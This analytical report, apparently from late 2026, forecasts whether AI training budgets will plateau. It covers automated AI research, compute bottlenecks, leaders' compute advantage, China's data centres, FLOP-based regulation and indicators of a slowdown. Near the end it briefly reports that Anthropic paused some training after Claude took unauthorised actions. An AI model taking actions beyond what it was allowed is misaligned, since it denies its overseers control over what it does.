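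| Extend Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model and keep the cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less informative than it seems. All of them rely on recent data about Anthropic, and a mistake in METR's estimate would affect several at once. But none of the forecasts is later than mid-2028, and few banks expect spending to level off before then.

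In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that, leaving aside automated research, they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow progress. The METR report later changed their view of automated research.

Dwarkesh Patel also changed position. In 2025, Patel expected progress after 2030 to depend on algorithms, and now expects AI to find them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has recently done best, where persistence and wide knowledge of existing ideas matter more than new theory.

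In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Whether compute limits automated research

Automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. How much this holds them back depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Ryan Greenblatt's model, as described by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, allows a good deal of replacement:

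progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute held constant, a tenfold increase in labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and adding more labour can speed it up without limit. Under the stricter assumption that experiments take a fixed amount of time, the speedup has a limit. Suppose 55% of a project's time goes to thinking and coding and 45% to waiting for results. Even if AI makes the thinking and coding instant, the project finishes only 2.2 times as fast.

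| Speed-up of researchers' own work | Progress in Greenblatt's model | Progress if experiments take fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.0× |
| 100× | 12.6× | 2.2× |

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's methods are already improving two to three times as fast as before, which is close to or above the limit in the last column. Either the stricter assumption is wrong, or Anthropic has also run many more experiments.

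Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but now thinks that extra experiments explain much of the acceleration. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in compute for training but not for experiments. When researchers become more productive, giving them more chips becomes more worthwhile. If compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast as usual under Greenblatt's model. Allowing for such growth, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

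Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute is consistent with this explanation. It more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but would only have doubled at its long-run growth rate. Higher prices and more customers account for some of the increase, so the spending figures do not show how much went to experiments.

Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that staff report. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers work seven times as fast with AI would rather lose 91% of its research compute than give up the AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. But OpenAI asked them to compare frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so that figure leaves out any speed-up they already had from GPT-5.2.

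This disagreement matters for a plateau because acceleration that comes from more experiments would fade on a flat budget, while acceleration from better AI researchers could continue. But AI researchers also need chips. According to Dwarkesh Patel, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers each went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 during the summer of 2026. On a flat budget, that work would compete with experiments and training runs for chips.

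Some forecasts assume that compute will not be a serious bottleneck. A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues include among their methods, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software-only singularity happens. In that scenario, AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more hardware. Because the model assumes this scenario, it can't be used to estimate how likely the scenario is.

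Automating AI research may also fail to transform the economy. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast AI has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it does little to refute their argument.

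### When a plateau would change a timeline

A plateau in 2028 or later would hardly change the forecast of someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, because most of their probability falls before the plateau, as in the top row of the invented example. AI that capable would also bring in revenue, which would probably postpone the plateau.

A compute slowdown would matter much more if AI was by then a strong assistant but still could not replace researchers. Suppose growth in compute for experiments falls from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year. In Greenblatt's model, AI would have to double researchers' speed every year, on top of the growth in labour before the slowdown, to keep methods improving at the old pace. After five years, the extra speed-up would have to be about 33-fold. Even then, overall progress would be slower than before the slowdown, because training runs would also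 grow more slowly.

The economist Ege Erdil's forecast gives this case substantial probability. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and has a median of 2040 for full automation. If both figures described the same event, they would imply a chance of about 10% a year until 2029 and 4% a year after that. These rates are close to the middle row of the example, although Erdil may expect the lower later chance for reasons other than compute.

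For a forecaster who thinks that compute is the reason, the date of the plateau matters a great deal. With a yearly chance of 10% during the fast period and 3% afterward, the cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2044 if the fast period ends in 2028, in 2039 if it ends in 2030, and around the end of 2034 if it ends in 2032. One year at 10% has about the same effect on the cumulative chance as three and a half years at 3%.

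A plateau would again make little difference if the main obstacle lay outside the developers' data centres, for example if hospitals, courts and factories took decades to reorganise around AI, or if AI needed data that only years of practical work could supply.

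## Whether leaders would lose their compute advantage

A spending plateau could help smaller developers catch up, depending on whose spending stops growing and how we measure the lead. We can measure it as a *ratio*, the leader's compute divided by the follower's, or as a *time lag*, how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. If everyone's spending levels off together, the ratio stays the same and the lag grows.

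### Ratio and time lag

When leader and follower grow at the same constant rate, the two measures are related by:

lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 1.7 years behind if both grow their compute fourfold a year, and 6.8 years behind if both grow it 1.4-fold a year.

Once the plateau began, the lag would lengthen gradually, by about nine months each year, because the follower would at first still be reaching levels that the leader had passed quickly during the boom. The lag would take 6.8 years to reach its full length, which is also 6.8 years.

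If compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, a leader with flat spending increases its compute 1.4-fold a year, while a follower that doubles its spending every year increases its compute 2.8-fold. The leader's advantage halves each year, so the follower closes a tenfold gap in about 3.3 years.

In every row of this table, the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and a lag of 1.7 years.

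| Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Ratio after 3 years | Lag after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 4× | 10 | 1.7 years |
| 1.4× | 1.4× | 10 | 3.9 years |
| 4× | 1.4× | 233 | 3.9 years |
| 1.4× | 2.8× | 1.25 | 0.7 years |

The lag is 3.9 years whether or not the leader's compute keeps growing, because the follower reaches the same level in both cases and the leader passed that level before the plateau. The gap in compute, however, is tenfold if the leader plateaus and 233-fold if it keeps growing.

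The last row requires the follower to eventually match the leader's spending. A government or a rich company that started late might do that. But if the leader's budget stopped growing because AI earned too little, investors would probably not keep doubling the follower's. The follower has a better chance if a local constraint, such as a power shortage, holds the leader back. If the follower's spending levels off at half the leader's, the lag settles at about two years.

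The lag in capability is shorter than the lag in compute because methods also improve. If methods improve threefold a year for everyone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 11 months behind in capability during the boom and 19 months behind on a plateau. If methods instead improve at the same rate as compute, their progress also slows on the plateau, and the lag rises from 10 months during the boom to 3.4 years.

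### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens when hardware and methods improve for everyone. A developer's investment buys compute, and its methods turn that compute into performance. Improvements in either have two effects:

- The *access effect* lowers the investment needed for a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
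- The *performance effect* raises the performance that a given investment buys, so developers with large budgets also get better models.

In one example, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual each keep their spending constant. They gain the same new ability one after another. By the time the individual gains it, the large investor has moved on to abilities that nobody else can afford.

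The example fits a plateau better than it fitted the boom, because Pilz, Heim and Brown note that large investors were then raising their spending much faster than others, which widened their lead. On a plateau, their lead would stop widening, but they would still reach new abilities first.

Smaller developers would also wait longer before they could afford to match older models. A training run of Grok 4's size costs about $700 million. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and training methods improve threefold, matching that model three years later costs about $9 million. If training methods also improve only 1.4-fold a year, matching it costs $93 million.

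Followers catch up in practice if improving models stops making them more useful. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains hardly mattered. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect leaders to lose their performance advantage in such fields, though they might keep their customers through products that are hard to switch away from. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a small advantage can stay valuable.

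### How many models pass a fixed amount of compute

The access effect also applies to raw compute, because better hardware makes a fixed number of operations cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass given compute levels. It first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from investment, price-performance and run length. It then distributes the year's other models below that run as they were distributed in 2010–2024, adjusting for the number expected near the top.

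| Scenario | Cost of the largest training system in 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the systems already under construction, and investment then levels off. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP still rises from about 10 by 2027 to 61 by 2030, because that level is by then well below the largest runs. A spending plateau makes a bigger difference at the highest thresholds, which only developers with the largest budgets can reach.

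The conservative scenario also assumes that developers publish fewer models, so the plateau accounts for only part of the gap between 61 and 235. In a sensitivity test, Epoch AI found that the number of models and the spread of compute among them affected the count more than investment did.

The projections cover only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and count several versions built on one base model as a single model. The true number of models well below the frontier could be four or more times the projected number. But the median projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 now looks high, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level.

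### China's position in 2026

The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese developers and were some months behind the leading closed models in late 2026. China was much further behind in data centre capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

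Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has had 81,000 H100-equivalents since August 2026, or 5% of Colossus 2's 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 104,000, or 7% of that 1.5 million, after another building opens in December.

The largest site in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger was two years behind. Both the ratio and the lag are set to grow:

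| | August 2026 | Early 2028 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 141,000 |
| Largest site, H100-equivalents | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 3.7 million (Hyperion) |
| Ratio | about 18 | about 26 |
| When the largest site passed Horinger's level | August 2024 | By February 2025 |
| Lag | 2 years | about 3 years |

The 1.5 million figure for Colossus 2 dates from a few months after August, so the first ratio is slightly too high. One site is also weak evidence about a whole country, but national totals show a large gap too. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute had fallen to just over 5% by the end of 2025. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents in total, compared with 1.74 million used by OpenAI alone.

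US export controls keep the leaders' compute advantage large, because Huawei doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory to replace the restricted chips in large numbers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, while its advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these changes would reduce Nvidia's advantage in total computing power produced from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold.

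A change in export controls could alter the ratio much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would also provide about three times the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

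Chinese models can be much closer to the frontier than Chinese data centres are, partly because training many frontier models does not require the largest sites. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. According to Epoch AI, the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone and poorly documented, so the run might take longer in practice. Learning from the outputs of larger models also helps Chinese models stay close to the frontier.

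A shortage of chips probably limits a developer less in training a single model than in running experiments and serving users, which take most of its compute. If finding new methods depends heavily on experiments, a developer with few chips could match the leaders' new models for a while and still fall behind in finding the next method.

### What could preserve or erode a lead

Secret training methods would become more valuable once spending plateaus. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov estimates that the new methods of 2026 give about three times as much effective compute. A follower without them needs three times the compute to match the leader. Growing compute that much takes 10 months at fourfold growth a year, but 3.3 years at 1.4-fold.

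Leading developers guard such methods closely. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Pilz, Heim and Brown note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They expect secret methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. A slump in funding might speed the spread if it put many researchers out of work.

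Revenue also helps the leader pay for training after investors become cautious. But the order of the leading developers can change quickly while budgets are growing. At recent growth rates in compute spending, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in about a year. If both budgets stopped growing before then, OpenAI would keep its lead.

Ownership of chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies have other businesses to support them, so they could outlast specialised rivals in a slump and buy the chips of those that went bankrupt. However, bankruptcies could also add a lot of compute to the rental market at low prices, which would let universities and small companies run training they couldn't afford before.

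Leaders can also give up much of their advantage by releasing a model's parameters, which lets others use and modify the model without paying for the training run. Theft of the parameters has the same effect. In both cases, followers still lack the compute to train the model's successor.

### Rules that rely on compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks, while California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶. Such a threshold works well if few developers can afford that much compute and if the most dangerous abilities require it.

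A spending plateau would help keep the number of models above a 10²⁶ FLOP regulatory threshold manageable. A training run of that size costs about $140 million, and with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, the price would take almost seven years to fall to $14 million. But if training methods keep improving threefold a year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after only 2.1 years, so increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold.

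During the boom, the more visible problem is the number of models above a fixed threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will need either many more staff or a threshold that changes over time. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, which are at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and that small companies would find compliance costs harder to bear.

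Sacks has a point about cost, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $14 million. But Anthropic's disclosure undermines the case for a much higher threshold. A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would miss most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, and even 10²⁶ would miss them. Lawmakers could avoid this gap by regulating all advanced models from any developer that has exceeded the threshold once or that spends at least a certain amount on compute.

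The disclosure also started a debate about international agreements that would rely on inspectors finding large groups of chips. One user, backslashN, called the disclosure "really bad news" for such proposals. One proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Another user in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

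Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With methods three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would not require hiding much hardware. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8,000 for a year. The 29,000 chips are about 0.15% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. If public methods then became three times as efficient each year for two years, 900 chips could achieve the same result in a year. An agreement that also slowed research on methods would keep the necessary cluster large for longer, but Plan A's requirement to publish methods works against this.

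Developers have begun to discuss limits that do not depend on compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Developers would not cross a limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Unlike a FLOP threshold, a limit on loss automatically accounts for better pretraining methods. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

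## Signs that training budgets are levelling off

Developers rarely publish what they spend on their largest training runs, so outsiders have to look for signs of a plateau in other figures. Some of these change about two years before a new training system starts running, and others only after the models trained on it are released. The table gives rough estimates of when each figure changes, based on the construction and delivery times in earlier sections.

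| Indicator | Lead over the largest training runs | Reading in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers' orders and factory investment | About 2 years | Growing, limited by supply |
| Power contracts and construction | 1 to 2 years | Growing, perhaps more slowly |
| Capital expenditure plans | About a year | Growing fast |
| Borrowing and share prices | Up to a year | Mixed |
| Developers' revenue and compute contracts | 6 to 12 months | Growing fast, some figures conflict |
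| Chip rental prices | None | Rising when last reported, in May |
| Size of released models | 6 to 12 months late | Unclear |

### Chip orders and factories

Chip designers such as Nvidia and Broadcom have to reserve wafers, packaging and memory long before they sell a chip, and factories have to order new machines more than a year ahead. If designers expected flat demand, they would stop raising their reservations while data centres were still installing chips ordered earlier.

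AI chip sales were still growing quickly in autumn 2026. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year before, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter. But customers probably ordered most of those chips months earlier, so sales are a poor measure of current orders.

Memory makers' plans extend further into the future. TrendForce forecasts only 27% more server and high-bandwidth memory in 2027, which could mean either that factories can't expand faster or that buyers want less. In July it also expected memory prices to keep rising, which points to a shortage. During shortages, buyers also reserve more than they need and cancel later, which is the main source of false signals in order books.

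### Power and construction

Satellite images show data centres long before they open. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the very large sites opening in 2028 should already be visible.

Those sites suggest that the record for computing capacity at one site may grow more slowly. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would rise from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to about 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects only 3.7 million by then, or growth of about 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. An existing site could still expand faster than planned.

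The largest site is also a poor guide to the total capacity of a developer that spreads its chips across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five under construction for Anthropic, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment. The biggest has 430 megawatts, so none of them would set the record for a single site.

Companies can sign power contracts before construction begins, but these contracts are less reliable evidence than construction, since a company can reserve electricity for a site it never builds. Neither a contract nor a photograph of a building's roof shows whether the chips at a site will train models or serve users.

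### Capital expenditure plans

Companies tell investors their spending plans a few quarters ahead, and chips then take another quarter or two to install. In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest cloud companies were still spending 84% more than a year earlier.

These totals can be misleadingly low or high. Late deliveries lowered Microsoft's spending that quarter, which isn't evidence of weaker demand, and higher memory prices accounted for most of the increase in Amazon's planned spending.

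### Share prices and borrowing

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly American technology shares, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. On 4 December the Nasdaq was slightly lower than after the November drop.

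Share prices react quickly, but they often fall without a later cut in investment. The autumn fall was also small compared with the 86% that equipment makers' shares lost in the telecoms crash.

Two weeks after the November drop, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That would pay for two years of compute at the company's third-quarter rate. Investors were evidently paying less for AI shares in general but were still willing to give a leading developer a great deal of money.

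Loans give more direct evidence, because lenders charge more interest when they see a higher risk that a developer will stop paying. In the deal that Epoch AI studied, investors committed $34.5 billion for Google TPU systems that Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic defaulted. The largest part of the protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%.

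The gap of 2.75 percentage points is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Paying the higher rate on the $24 billion as well would cost about $660 million a year, less than 2% of what Anthropic was spending on compute by the third quarter. Higher interest rates alone would therefore hardly slow a developer like Anthropic. It would slow down if lenders refused to lend, and the first sign of that would probably be fewer deals without a supplier's guarantee.

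Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Broadcom was backing a $63 billion chip deal by November. Lending on this scale is evidence against a plateau, but it depends increasingly on the credit of suppliers who profit from the sale. It is also a slow indicator in one respect, because lenders in the TPU deal pay out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Chips would therefore keep arriving for months after new lending stopped.

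### Revenue and contracts

Developers can commit to larger systems when their revenue grows. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

The figures for OpenAI's revenue are hard to reconcile. You and Bye put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in late August, three times as much as a year earlier. But Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset* puts its second-quarter revenue at only about $6.7 billion, 18% more than in the first quarter. That is about $27 billion a year, which would have grown to about $32 billion by late August at the same rate. Either growth accelerated over the summer or the two figures measure different things. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so if the lower figure is right, the company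 relies heavily on investors.

Anthropic's figures are more consistent. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and Dina reports that compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third. A third-quarter compute bill of nearly $10 billion therefore implies revenue of about $17 billion, almost 50% more than in the second. The compute bill grew even faster, by about two thirds.

Contracts give a longer view of future spending than revenue does. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes the $567 billion from the prospectus for the share sale, while *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's chip contracts at $800 billion. The two figures presumably cover different commitments. Even the lower one equals 14 years of spending at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic plans to grow a great deal. But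 $567 billion is a maximum, and a developer short of money would try to renegotiate. Until it did, fixed payments could keep spending high for some time after revenue fell short of expectations.

### Rental prices and released models

Rental prices show whether there are currently too many chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the hourly price rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI estimated that month that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Both readings predate the fall in share prices.

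If new chips offer 1.4 times as much speed per dollar each year, the rental price of an old chip should drop by nearly 30% a year even when demand is healthy. Only a faster fall would suggest a glut. A high rental price may come entirely from demand for serving users rather than training.

Released models are the last indicator to change, because a training run takes months and the developer must then refine and test the model. Developers also keep most model sizes secret, and they can improve models without making them larger, as Anthropic did for most of 2026. Kaplan and OpenAI's Pachocki have each published curves showing their companies' pretraining loss falling over time. Those curves can't replace FLOP counts, because both larger runs and better methods reduce the loss.

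### When the total rises but training does not

All the spending figures so far combine training with serving users. Suppose a developer's compute bill rises from $40 billion to $60 billion while the share for serving users rises from 40% to 60%. Spending on research and training stays at $24 billion. Cloud companies would report rising capital expenditure even though training budgets had stopped growing.

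OpenAI has shifted its compute toward serving users, which took about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. Anthropic seems to have moved the other way. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on serving users. According to Downing, serving users took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the money went to research and development.

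The 2025 split is rough because Epoch AI inferred the cost of serving users from Anthropic's profit margin. But more than half of $8.9 billion is more than $4.45 billion, so Anthropic spent more on research compute in six months than in all of 2025. This is the best evidence that a leading developer's training budget was still rising in 2026, although research compute includes experiments as well as final training runs.

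In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers regularly publish how they allocate their compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first results, for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% of research and development compute, and research done by AI itself took about 12%.

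An outsider cannot identify a plateau from those two percentages, because they show how Anthropic divided its research compute but not how much it had. They also cover a single week, which may fall before or after a large training run. An outsider would also need the total, published every quarter, with final training runs listed separately from experiments.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies make regular disclosures, checked by an independent auditor, and move compute away from capabilities research. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, then reduces the research share to 19%. This would cut its research compute by a factor of 3.4 without the company buying fewer chips. If its total compute kept growing fourfold a year, research compute would return to its old level in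 less than 11 months.

### A postponed training run

Developers can also hold back for safety reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal "speed limits" on AI development but opposes a complete stop. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident caused the delay.

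According to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to other projects, including alignment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had already paused some training by the start of September, after Claude took unauthorised actions.

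One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be part of the normal cycle, with Anthropic using the time and chips to refine models it had just pretrained. Another thought an insider would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this without figures on how Anthropic allocated its chips during those months.

A single six-week delay hardly affects the trend. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a run that starts six weeks late is about 17% smaller than the trend predicts for its date, which is far less than the uncertainty in estimates for undisclosed models. Several longer delays in a row could look like a plateau, but only in model size. Anthropic has to keep paying for its leased chips during a pause, and it has no reason to cancel orders for new ones if it expects to resume. In a real plateau, chip orders and construction would stop growing too.

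### A rule for calling a plateau

A plateau has probably begun if both of these hold for four quarters in a row:

- OpenAI and Anthropic together spend no more on research and training compute than they did a year earlier, after inflation.
- Chip suppliers' orders and new data centre construction have also stopped growing.

The second condition rules out most deliberate pauses and a simple shift of chips from training to serving users. A full year is needed because late deliveries and new chip generations can distort single quarters.

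Growth of more than 50% year over year in either developer's spending on research and training compute, for two quarters in a row, counts as evidence against a plateau, regardless of share prices or the size of released models. A smaller rise could come mostly from higher chip prices. Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 was well over 50% higher than a year earlier.
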